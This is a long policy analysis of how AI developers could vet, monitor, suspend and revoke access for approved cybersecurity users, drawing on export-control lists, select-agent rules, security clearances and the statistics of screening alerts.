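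Ownership can be a more mechanical trigger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company if one listed firm owns 30% and another owns 20%. Previously, the restrictions applied only to companies named on the list. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the bureau published the rule in September 2025, suspended it less than two months later during trade talks with China, and set November 10, 2026 as its new effective date.

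A fixed ownership threshold, such as 50% of the shares, is easy to apply, but it would miss a 49% owner who appoints the directors. An AI company could require a new application when control passes to a new owner, and a simple report when anyone acquires a quarter of the shares. Access could normally continue during the review, unless the new owner or location would have made the user ineligible when it first applied.

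### Legal bars and the Ivins case

The select-agent rules distinguish facts that end a person's access outright from facts that leave officials a choice. A federal criminal statute, 18 USC 175b, forbids certain "restricted persons" to possess select agents. They include:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives from justice and unlawful users of controlled drugs
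- people with a past commitment to a mental institution or a legal finding of mental incapacity
- people in the United States unlawfully
- nationals of countries that the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents, and anyone acting for those governments
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- members and agents of terrorist organisations

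Under the select-agent regulations (42 CFR part 73), officials must deny or revoke the access of anyone in these categories. They may deny, limit or revoke a person's access when a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects that person of a terrorism offence, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power.

Most of the outright bars depend on facts on record, so nobody has to decide whether the person is dangerous. This makes the bars consistent and quick to apply, but also crude. A microbiologist under indictment for tax fraud loses access just as one under indictment for assault does, and someone with no record passes.

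Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, passed the Army's vetting. The Justice Department later concluded that he had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2000 he had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague and told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. A panel made up mostly of psychiatrists reviewed his medical records after his death and reported in 2011 that the Army could have learned enough to disqualify him. He had signed releases for his records, but nobody followed up. The Army restricted his laboratory access only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his home.

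Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case against him. The National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. But the failure to follow up the warning signs was serious whether or not he sent the letters. None of the outright bars had excluded him. A colleague and a counsellor each knew of some of the warning signs, and others were in a medical file.

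The panel also had the benefit of hindsight, and most people who see a psychiatrist are no danger to anyone. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous select agents have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. Their procedures must include ways for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. An AI company has too little contact with a customer's staff to do this itself, and it should not read their medical records. But it can require the customer to report when a manager removes someone from sensitive work.

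### Clearance guidelines and continuous vetting

US officials who decide on security clearances use 13 published guidelines to weigh warning signs. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. For example, unpaid debts count against a person, but less so if they followed an illness or divorce and the person has acted responsibly since. Under the guideline on psychological conditions, officials may not count it against someone merely that they have had counselling.

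An AI company has no legitimate interest in most of these subjects. The guidelines on protected information and information technology are the most relevant, since a tester who has leaked a client's data or broken into an employer's network may well misuse a powerful model too.

Clearance holders must also report changes in their own lives, including foreign travel, some foreign contacts, arrests and bankruptcy. They must report certain worrying conduct by other clearance holders too. Because people have the least reason to report the facts most likely to lose them their jobs, the government also does its own checks. It used to reinvestigate people at fixed intervals, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. It now relies on continuous vetting, which searches official records automatically and sends an alert when it finds a possible concern. One source is Rap Back,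 an FBI service that reports arrests in real time. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA is Expanding Rap Back Enrollment Population* reports that the government is extending the service to contractor staff without clearances. Contractors under continuous vetting must still submit an updated questionnaire, according to ExecutiveGov.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts 78% of the vetted federal workforce in continuous vetting, compared with 54% of "nonsensitive public trust" staff, who could damage public trust in the government, but not national security, by abusing their positions. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) gives a total of about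 4.18 million people for fiscal year 2025.

In an earlier edition of the Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, DCSA estimated that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. Much of this gain comes from not waiting for the next scheduled check. If problems arise evenly over time, a check every five years finds them an average of two and a half years after they arise, and a check every ten years takes five.

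The same edition reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or about 47,000 for 4.18 million people. The system finds problems faster than DCSA can resolve them. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the number of alerts waiting for further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter.

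*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated 92% as low risk and 2%, or about 10,000, as high risk. The 13-day average may be rough, since government auditors found in December 2025 that 86% of the timeliness data they reviewed from vetting agencies was inaccurate. An alert can also hurt someone before anyone resolves it. A contractor's security director told an advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes.

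Even a resolved alert may not lead to action. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) covers an inspector general's report on such cases. DHS disputed the suggestion that the employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. Before an AI company starts monitoring its vetted users, it should work out how many alerts its staff can read and who will have to act on them.

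### Suspected misuse

Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Few attackers will state their intent, so a reviewer will more often see a request that either an attacker or an authorised tester could have written.

Some legitimate work resembles an attack by design. In adversary emulation, which Red Team Access permits, testers copy the methods of a particular hacking group to see whether the client notices. A detector built to recognise that group ought to flag them. An analyst studying malware may ask how it hides from antivirus software, which the malware's author would also want to know. The client's permission separates the tester from the attacker, but it is normally in a signed contract rather than in the prompt, and an attacker can paste a forged contract into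 the prompt.

A block is weak evidence of misuse. Both companies warn approved users that the safeguards will still stop some permitted work, and OpenAI lists ambiguity as one reason. A developer that opened a case after every block would spend much of its time investigating permitted work. Better grounds for review include a target outside the agreed test, repeated rewording of a refused request, and use of a tester's account after the tester has left the firm.

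The reviewer can then ask to see the authorisation for that test. In-house teams with Red Team Access have promised Anthropic that they will get approval before each test, so a record should exist. If the authorisation covers the target, the reviewer can close the case. If the firm has no record, or if the requests suggest an attack in progress, the developer has reason to suspend access while it investigates.

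Users can also break the rules without meaning harm. Anthropic can remove a customer for serving clients without approval, but a customer on a Team plan can't limit its access to internal work. Anthropic therefore tells approved Team customers not to use the same organisation to serve clients until it has approved the service. A small consultancy could break this rule on its first day of access by continuing its usual client work. Unless the firm hid what it was doing, the developer could tell it to stop and apply for approval, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

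Monitoring would probably miss this breach, because a consultant's prompts look much the same whether the work is for a client or for the consultancy. It can also miss more dangerous conduct. A tester can build an exploit for an authorised test and use it elsewhere a month later, when the model is no longer involved. An attacker can divide a job among several accounts or several companies' models so that each part looks harmless.

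Anthropic's data-retention exemptions create another monitoring gap. OpenAI requires projects with zero data retention to set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. A developer that can't examine use directly has to rely more on asking the customer.

### Refused and blocked checks

A customer may refuse to answer or be unable to. Export officials face the same problem when they visit foreign buyers to confirm that each buyer is genuine and is using the goods as declared. These end-use checks take place before the government grants a licence or after the goods arrive. Officials rate each check favourable, unfavourable or, if they could not complete it, unverified.

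If officials can't verify a company through a check, they may add it to the Unverified List. The eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed* gives three examples of when this can happen: the company can't show what happened to the goods, officials can't find or contact it, or its government prevents the visit. A listed company can still buy American goods, but exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it. Before supplying goods that need no licence, the exporter must get a signed statement in which the company says how it will use them and agrees to cooperate with checks on transactions from the past five years.

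The list exists because a failed check may not be the company's fault. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that if nothing links the company's conduct to the failure, there may be no basis for putting it on the much stricter Entity List. Under the Bureau's *Control Policy* (2024), a company that itself refuses a visit, gives false information or stalls can go straight to the Entity List. The Bureau (2025) listed AR Sales, an Indian firm, for diverting or trying to divert American goods to Russia and for evasive behaviour that obstructed checks.

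In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also made a government's sustained refusal to cooperate a ground for putting a company on the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* sets out the time limits in the accompanying policy:

1. The bureau requests a check.
2. If nobody has completed the check within 60 days, the bureau starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
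3. If the company's government still prevents the check 60 days after the listing, the bureau starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

A company could thus go from no restrictions to the Entity List in a little over four months because of something its government did. The first companies at risk were Chinese. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022) reported that the bureau put the chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and 30 others on the Unverified List the day it announced the policy. About two months later, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022), a senior official said China's commerce ministry had changed its attitude and was allowing checks. The timing suggests the deadline worked, though the United States had also just imposed sweeping chip controls on China.

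Companies can leave the Unverified List by being verified or by being moved to the stricter Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List* describes a revision in which the bureau removed seven companies after verifying them and moved one Russian party to the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security often failed to follow up its own findings. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when officials made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. Only eight of the 94 checks they rated unverified led to a place on the Unverified List. Listing wasn't mandatory in every case, but staff admitted they should have nominated the parties in 19 other cases.

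Staff were also supposed to put every unverified party on an internal watch list within days. They did so promptly in 26 cases, took more than a year in 23 (706 days in one), and never did it in 15. Officials blamed staff turnover and the workload that followed the invasion of Ukraine. The bureau was also checking less than 1% of exported items, so most buyers never had the chance to refuse a visit.

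When a developer asks a customer for records, its system can automatically set a deadline, remind the reviewer and lower the customer's tier if nobody responds in time. The developer still needs to find out why the records are missing. A testing firm may have promised its client confidentiality, or local law may forbid it to send logs abroad. Like a company whose government bars inspectors, such a firm isn't to blame, but the developer knows little about what it did. The developer could accept redacted records or an outside auditor's report, and withdraw only the capabilities whose use it can't otherwise check. If a firm could share the records but refuses, the developer has reason to doubt the firm itself.

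### Failure to report an incident

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually get from livestock, after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. The select-agent rules require laboratories to report such an exposure immediately. The university did not report it to the CDC until April 2007, after a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, requested its records. It had also failed to report blood tests suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

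The CDC halted the university's work with the brucellosis bacterium that April and all its select-agent work at the end of June. Inspectors then found further violations, including access by unapproved people. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

If the university had reported the incident promptly, the CDC might have inspected only one chamber and one procedure. Once the CDC learned that the university had stayed silent, it had reason to doubt everything else the university had told it. AI developers also depend on customers to report problems, because they can't see most of what happens on their customers' systems. If a firm conceals stolen credentials for a month, the developer should examine the theft and recheck the security controls the firm attested to when it applied. A firm that never noticed the theft has a security problem, but it hasn't concealed anything.

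Harsh penalties can also discourage reporting. A firm that expects to lose its access even if it reports stolen credentials may hide the theft and hope the developer doesn't find out. A developer could promise that a prompt and honest report won't in itself end a user's access, while keeping the right to block the stolen credentials at once.

A developer will find it hard to catch users who stay silent anyway. The Sunshine Project could use a public-records law against a state university, but no such law covers a private testing firm. The developer is more likely to hear from the firm's clients or former employees, who need a published contact address and assurance that the developer won't give their names to the firm.

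## How much evidence is enough, and who decides

A trigger only opens a review. Someone then has to judge whether the facts justify acting, and an evidence standard sets how strong the evidence must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The three older systems have different standards, but all require much less than that because they decide who may keep a privilege rather than who goes to prison.

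### The legal standards

To put a foreign company on the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this wording in an August 2008 rule (Federal Register, 2008), and it appears in BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk of...*. The Supreme Court had used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to describe what a police officer needs before stopping and frisking someone. Officials must be able to name the facts, so a hunch isn't enough. But the facts only have to show a significant risk, so a company can be listed even if it has done nothing wrong.

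A temporary denial order is an emergency measure that bars a person or company from dealing in American exports. Under eCFR's *Temporary denials*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation", which can be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood". BIS therefore doesn't need to know when the next violation will happen. It can argue from past conduct, by showing that earlier violations were significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, "rather than technical or negligent". An AI company could use the same distinction to separate a firm that forgot to replace its keys from one that hid its use behind a second account.

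Security clearances put the burden of proof on the holder, so the government needn't show that someone is dangerous. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) allow a person to keep a clearance only if that is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and add that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". If an official can't tell whether a holder's unexplained money came from an inheritance or a foreign government, the holder loses the clearance.

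The rule is less severe in practice than it sounds, because the official must first weigh the whole record, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the holder's age at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. Reporting the problem voluntarily counts in the holder's favour. The official can also recommend that the holder keep the clearance with a warning, or with measures that control a specific risk.

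The evidence needed to withdraw someone's access to pathogens depends on the reason for withdrawing it. An outright legal bar, such as an indictment, is enough by itself. For suspected terrorism, officials can act on a federal agency's reasonable suspicion. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* also lets them act when they determine that it is necessary to protect public health and safety, but doesn't specify how strong the evidence for that must be.

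AI companies have mostly left the standard open. In an approval e-mail that a customer posted in September 2026, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke access "if we determine" that activity falls outside the approved use cases. The terms Anthropic published a month later apply "if we see" activity that violates its policies. "Determine" suggests reaching a finding, whereas a reviewer might "see" a violation at first glance. Neither version specifies how sure Anthropic must be. OpenAI need only deem the action necessary. A court might still expect either company to act in good faith, but a user would struggle to prove that a company with sole discretion had too little evidence.

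### Votes to trust and votes to restrict

One committee decides who gets validated end-user status and who goes on the Entity List. Its members are officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, when appropriate, other departments. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* sets the voting rules for validated end-users, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* reproduces those for the Entity List.

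| List | Vote to trust a company | Vote to restrict a company |
|---|---|---|
| Validated end-users | Unanimous, to approve it | Majority, to remove it |
| Entity List | Unanimous, to remove it | Majority, to add it |

When four departments vote, three can restrict a company, but all four must agree to trust it. If each department independently has an 80% chance of trusting a good company, all four will trust it only 41% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of distrusting a bad company, at least three will do so 82% of the time. A bad company is therefore twice as likely to lose its validated status as a good one is to gain it, even when the evidence is equally strong. Real departments share files and talk to each other, so their votes aren't independent and the gap is probably smaller.

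A single department's veto isn't always final. If Commerce wants to take a company off the Entity List and Defense refuses, Commerce can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the President. The senior committee and the board don't have to be unanimous. The company can ask for removal, but it has no right to escalate the dispute.

The argument for this imbalance is that wrongly trusting a factory can do more harm than wrongly refusing it validated status. Sensitive equipment may reach an army and be impossible to recover, whereas a refused factory's suppliers can still apply for ordinary licences. Unanimity also makes use of what each department knows. Defense may have learned of a military customer that Commerce has never heard of, and three uninformed votes shouldn't outweigh that knowledge.

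That reasoning works better for validated status than for the Entity List, where a mistake can cut a company off from its American suppliers. One department could block a removal to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, and the company would suffer for it. The test for removal is also demanding. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk, but a company may struggle to prove how it will behave in the future. If it is easier to add companies than to remove them, wrongful listings will accumulate. The committee must review the list regularly, but this corrects mistakes only if its members are willing to change their minds.

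Cutting off a hospital's security team may help whoever is attacking the hospital, so restricting access isn't always the cautious choice. There is a good case for making the highest tiers hard to enter and for letting one reviewer suspend access quickly. Revocation is harder on the user and less urgent once access is suspended, so at least two people should have to agree to it, and one stubborn reviewer shouldn't be able to keep an innocent user out.

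### What one alert proves

Suppose a company has 10,000 vetted users, of whom 10 misuse their access. Its monitoring software flags 90% of the misusers, or 9 people, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged users, about 8%, are guilty. A reviewer who hears that the software is "90% accurate" may wrongly assume that a flagged user is probably guilty.

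The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined lie-detector tests using the same proportions, 10 spies among 10,000 government employees. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass. For these figures, the Council assumed a more accurate test than it believed the polygraph to be.

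The National Research Council calculated that the base rate, meaning the share of guilty people among those tested, matters far more than the accuracy of the test or the strictness of the pass mark. In one example, a person who failed had an 81% chance of being guilty if half of those tested were guilty. With the same test and one guilty person in 1,000, the chance was 0.4%. An AI company should therefore give more weight to an alert about a user whom a client has credibly accused than to the same alert from a routine scan of all users.

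The Council advised agencies that use polygraphs for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. The clearance guidelines similarly forbid officials to act against someone solely on an examiner's reading of the charts, even though they require any doubt to be resolved against the holder.

A doctor can follow a crude screening test with a better one. The Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. AI companies are in a better position, because a reviewer can ask a flagged tester for the client's written permission and check it with the client.

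### When to act

Whether 8.3% is enough depends on what the company plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that the user is misusing access. Let *C* be the cost of acting against an innocent user, and *H* the harm that acting prevents if the user is guilty. If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, since the action is a mistake only when the user is innocent. If it does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. Acting is better when

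*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost fifty years earlier. The 2024 paper gives the threshold as 1/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the harm of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. If *r* equals *H*/*C*, the two formulas are the same.

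Suppose a short suspension does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user, revocation does 20, and stopping a guilty user prevents 50. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. Suspension is then justified when the probability of guilt is above 1/51, or about 2%, and revocation when it is above 20/70, or about 29%. At 8.3%, the company should suspend the user but not revoke access.

Suspension is also the better choice when the effects are totaled across all 109 flagged users. Suspending everyone does about 100 units of harm to the innocent users and prevents 450 units of harm. Revoking everyone's access prevents the same 450 units but does about 2,000 units of harm to the innocent users.

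Now suppose a reviewer makes a second, independent finding, such as that the firm can't produce permission for the target. If this finding is 20 times more likely if the user is guilty than if they are innocent, it multiplies the odds of guilt by 20. The odds after the alert were 9 to 100, so they are now 180 to 100. That is a probability of about 64%, which is enough to justify revocation.

The second check also clears people. If 80% of guilty users and 4% of innocent ones lack permission, the reviewer will find about 7 guilty and 4 innocent users without it. About 2 of the roughly 98 users who do produce permission are guilty. That is 1.8%, just below the threshold for suspension, so all 98 should get their access back. The company will restore their access knowing that the group includes a couple of misusers it can't identify.

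If a company can't put numbers on *C* and *H*, Nixon and colleagues suggest calculating (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is how many times larger than the cost the harm must be for acting to make sense. When *p* is 8.3%, the harm must be 11 times the cost. A reviewer may find it easier to judge whether the harm is that much larger than to estimate either amount.

The clearance rule looks extreme by this standard. If "any doubt" meant a 1% chance that the holder was disloyal, revocation would make sense only if removing a disloyal holder prevented harm at least 99 times as great as the damage to an innocent holder's career. That may be true for someone with access to nuclear weapons designs, but it is harder to believe for a tester who checks the security of an online shop.

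### How the calculation can fail

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The table shows what the formula recommends after one alert when a single assumption changes.

| Assumption | Chance of guilt | Suspend above | Revoke above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 8.3% | 2.0% | 28.6% | Suspend |
| 1 misuser in 10,000 users | 0.9% | 2.0% | 28.6% | Leave access in place |
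| 100 misusers in 10,000 users | 47.6% | 2.0% | 28.6% | Revoke |
| Software flags 5% of innocent users | 1.8% | 2.0% | 28.6% | Leave access in place |
| Suspension costs 5, not 1 | 8.3% | 9.1% | 28.6% | Leave access in place |
| Acting prevents 10 units of harm, not 50 | 8.3% | 9.1% | 66.7% | Leave access in place |
| Acting prevents 1,000 units of harm | 8.3% | 0.1% | 2.0% | Revoke |

Nobody knows how many users misuse their access, because a company learns only about those it catches. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, but it is probably far higher for testers with Red Team Access than for ordinary defenders, so a company should measure it separately for each tier.

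The harm that suspension does to a firm also varies. It might be small in a quiet week and large while the firm is fighting off a break-in. If a guilty user can switch to another company's model, cutting off access prevents less harm, and with the figures in the table even the second finding wouldn't justify revocation.

The easiest mistake is to assume that separate pieces of evidence are independent. An alert from this software is 90 times more likely for a guilty user than for an innocent one. If the software flags the same user again the next day, a reviewer who treats the second alert as new evidence will raise the probability of guilt from 8.3% to 89% and revoke access. But the user may be an honest tester whose two-day project resembles an attack on both days, in which case the second alert adds almost nothing. Human review has the same weakness if the reviewer reads only the request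 that set off the alert. The review provides independent evidence when the reviewer checks something else, such as whether the client gave permission.

The formula also treats the probability of guilt and the size of the harm as independent. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes medical cases where this is true from those where the two are linked. They are probably linked here too, since a skilled attacker is likely to do more damage and to avoid detection. The misusers the software catches may therefore be the less dangerous ones.

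Finally, the formula compares acting with doing nothing. Once a suspension has stopped the harm, the company is choosing between revoking access and extending the suspension, and revocation prevents only the harm that would have occurred after the suspension ended. The 29% threshold is then too low, and the company can usually wait for better evidence.

The last row of the table shows how easily someone could abuse the method. A reviewer who wants to remove a user can imagine a disaster, particularly in biology, large enough for any suspicion to pass the test. The National Research Council considered the choice of threshold a value judgment and wanted elected officials or their delegates to make it. In a company, senior managers should set the values for each tier in advance, so that the person handling a case can't adjust them to fit the user.

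### Evidence the user can't see

A company may have good reasons to keep evidence from a user. Explaining exactly what set off an alert teaches an attacker how to avoid the next one, and a tip may come from an employee who would be fired if identified. But if the company withholds the evidence, an innocent user has no chance to explain it.

The older systems resolve this conflict in different ways. Officials issue a temporary denial order without a hearing, but the order must describe the expected violation and explain why there was no hearing. The government publishes the order, so officials may word these passages to protect national security, business secrets and the investigation.

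*Access to Classified Information* (The White House, 1995), the executive order that governs these decisions, entitles a person who loses a clearance to a written explanation as detailed as national security allows. The person loses any part of the review procedure that the agency head or principal deputy personally certifies would reveal classified information and damage national security. Under the order, that certification is conclusive.

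The law on pathogens offers a compromise between keeping evidence secret and letting the person answer it. Under *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (GovInfo), the health secretary may consider secret evidence when reviewing a decision to deny someone access. If the case goes to court and the judge decides the person should see part of that evidence, the government may black out sensitive details or provide a summary instead.

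An AI company could provide such a summary from the start. For example, it could tell the user, "On March 3, someone using your project asked for a working exploit against a hospital's patient records, which your authorisation doesn't cover." This reveals little about the detection software but gives the user a specific claim to answer, which "You violated our policies" does not. The user might reply that the hospital had extended the test the day before.

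If the company can't share even a summary of the evidence with the user, it should give that evidence less weight, because the user hasn't had a chance to explain it. Suppose the company believes a secret finding is 20 times more likely if the user is guilty than if the user is innocent, but an innocent explanation it hasn't thought of makes the true figure 4. The probability of guilt is then about 26%, not 64%, and falls short of the threshold for revocation. Secret evidence can still justify a short suspension, which needs much less proof. Before revoking access on secret evidence, the company could have an independent reviewer examine the full file under a duty of confidentiality.

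### Investigators and deciders

Someone who has spent three weeks building a case against a user is badly placed to judge it, because they have already decided the case is worth pursuing and will tend to read an ambiguous log as further proof.

The pathogen system separates investigating from deciding most clearly, because the FBI only reports what it finds and other officials decide what to do. Even when a federal agency reasonably suspects someone, the health secretary consults the Attorney General and then decides whether to limit or deny that person's access.

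The clearance rules define investigating agencies and deciding agencies separately, although one organisation can be both. DCSA investigates most Defense Department staff and also decides their cases, but uses different employees for each task. Anyone who loses a clearance must have a chance to appear in person before an authority "other than the investigating entity". Courts rarely review the decision itself, so this internal separation matters more than it would in fields where they do.

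Export control separates the roles of requesting and deciding less. BIS requests a temporary denial order, and one of its own senior officials, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, decides whether to issue it. If the target appeals, an administrative law judge from outside the bureau has ten working days to recommend a result, but the head of BIS makes the final decision. On the Entity List committee, the department that proposes a listing also votes on it, though it needs support from other departments to win.

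Anthropic's Safeguards Team signs its approval e-mails, but neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's addendum states who decides on a revocation or requires that person to be someone other than the investigator. Even a small company can separate the roles. One employee can gather the facts and write them up, including any that favour the user, and another who took no part in the investigation can decide. The investigator can still suspend access in an emergency, as long as the second employee reviews the suspension soon afterwards.

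Someone outside both roles should also check whether the monitoring software works. The National Research Council wanted much of the research on lie detection to be run by an organisation that was neither responsible for catching liars nor committed to a particular technique. A team that built an AI company's alert system has a similar stake in believing that its method works.

### Competitors and critics

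Separating the roles doesn't help much if both people work for a company that would like to remove the user. A vetted security firm may sell a product that competes with the developer's. A researcher may have embarrassed the developer by publishing a way around its safeguards. OpenAI's addendum would let it remove either one to protect "its business". Anthropic would need a policy violation, but people who study safeguards routinely set off alerts, so a developer that wanted to remove such a researcher could probably find a violation in the logs.

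A useful check is to compare the decision with how the developer treated other users in the same tier with similar records. If the developer warned ten firms for testing outside the agreed scope but revoked a competitor's access for the same conduct, it needs to explain the difference. This check is possible only if the developer keeps its past decisions in a form that allows comparison. The developer could also remove the customer's name from the file before the decision, although a reviewer may recognise a well-known researcher from the work alone.

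Employees who sell to the user, compete with it or have been the subject of its criticism should take no part in the case. When the conflict involves the whole company, an outside reviewer should decide whether to revoke access. The developer can still suspend access on its own if it suspects an attack, because an attack by a competitor does as much damage as any other.

Conflicts of interest can also affect the evidence. Penetration-testing firms compete for clients, and one may report another to the developer. A rival has a reason to complain whether or not the accusation is true, so the complaint alone barely changes the probability of guilt. The developer should check any verifiable details, such as a date, a target or a client's name, but shouldn't count the accusation as a second finding.

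## Suspension, notice and grace periods

A developer withdrawing a user's access can end it at once, suspend it while someone checks the facts, or announce an end date so the user can prepare. The choice depends mostly on what the user could do before access ends and how long an honest user would need to adjust.

If an intruder is using a testing firm's stolen credentials to attack a hospital, the developer should cut off the credentials first and explain afterwards. If software has flagged one of the firm's testers and a call to the client could settle the matter, a suspension of a day or two should be enough. If the developer has decided that small firms no longer qualify for the tier, the firm should have time to finish its contracts, since nobody is under suspicion.

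### Stopping at once

When officials suspend a laboratory's registration for select agents, the laboratory must immediately stop all work with the agents named in the order. Because it still holds the agents, it must also secure them against theft or release and follow instructions on what to do with them. An AI company's suspension notice should likewise state what the suspended firm must still do, such as preserve its logs and remove test accounts from a client's systems.

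A suspension can also end in stages. The CDC halted work at Fort Detrick in July 2019, let some research restart that November, and allowed the rest the following spring.

Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, export officials can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence "without notice". They can also issue a temporary denial order of up to 180 days without first telling the target. The target can appeal at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

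The renewal process is more open. Under the rules in the eCFR, the bureau must decide whether to seek renewal at least 20 days before the order expires, and it must normally send its request to the target. The target can object in writing up to seven days before expiry and can demand a hearing. Surprise is useful only for the first order, so there is little reason to exclude the target from the renewal decision. An AI company could likewise require its second reviewer to hear from the user before extending a suspension.

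### Suspensions that drag on

The law doesn't limit how many times officials can renew a temporary denial order. The Bureau of Industry and Security first issued one against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, in March 2008. The bureau's *Order Renewing Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* lists a long series of renewals, and Akin's *New Updates for 02-Nov-2025* (2025) reports another, for a full year. By then the order had lasted more than 17 years, too long to count as a pause while officials check the facts. Each renewal may still have been justified, since officials can renew for a year at a time only when they see a pattern of apparent violations.

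An expired order can cause a different problem, because the person it named may no longer be able to get it overturned. Federal Register's *In the Matter of* (2026) covers Hans De Geetere, a Belgian businessman. The order against him expired in February 2023 and was not renewed. He appealed three years later, citing new evidence from the Belgian government. The judge recommended dismissing the appeal because there was no longer an order to overturn, and added that he could not require a public correction even if the original order had been a mistake. When an AI company lets a suspension lapse without finding a violation, it should record that it found none, so that the suspension doesn't count against the user later.

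Security clearance suspensions often drag on because nobody decides the case. The Defense Civilian Personnel Advisory Service's *Indefinite Suspension for Security Clearance Cases* (2024) describes the Defense Department's procedure. The office that decides on clearances sends the employee a letter saying it intends to suspend their eligibility, and the employee has 30 days to respond. Local security staff cut off access to classified information, and the supervisor decides whether to suspend the employee from work until the office reaches a decision.

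A suspension from work must have an "ascertainable end", meaning an event that will end it (FELTG, *Indefinite Suspensions*). That event can be the clearance decision itself, which may be a long way off. The Washington Times (2024) reported that over five years the FBI had suspended the clearances of 106 employees for at least six months, and that they waited an average of 527 days for a decision. The average for all suspensions must be lower, because this figure excludes those that ended within six months. One FBI employee went without pay for about 15 months before the bureau decided to revoke his clearance (Government Executive, 2024). Justice Department policy let employees contest a suspension only at the end of the process, even if they believed it was retaliation for whistleblowing.

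Some suspensions never lead to a decision. *Security Clearances* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the central clearance offices never heard the cases of about 11,500 people in the Army, Navy and Air Force, 70% of those suspended for security reasons. Their clearances stayed suspended indefinitely, which had much the same effect as revocation without anyone having to justify it. The figures are more than thirty years old, but an AI company with a long review queue could easily make the same mistake.

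The low evidence threshold for suspension makes sense only if the suspension is short. A testing firm that loses its tools for 527 days will probably lose its clients. A company should give each suspension an end date, perhaps 14 days away, when access returns unless a second person extends the suspension in writing. Automatic restoration is risky at the highest tiers, where an attacker could regain access because a reviewer was on holiday. At those tiers, a missed deadline could send the case to a senior manager instead.

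### The chip plants' 120 days

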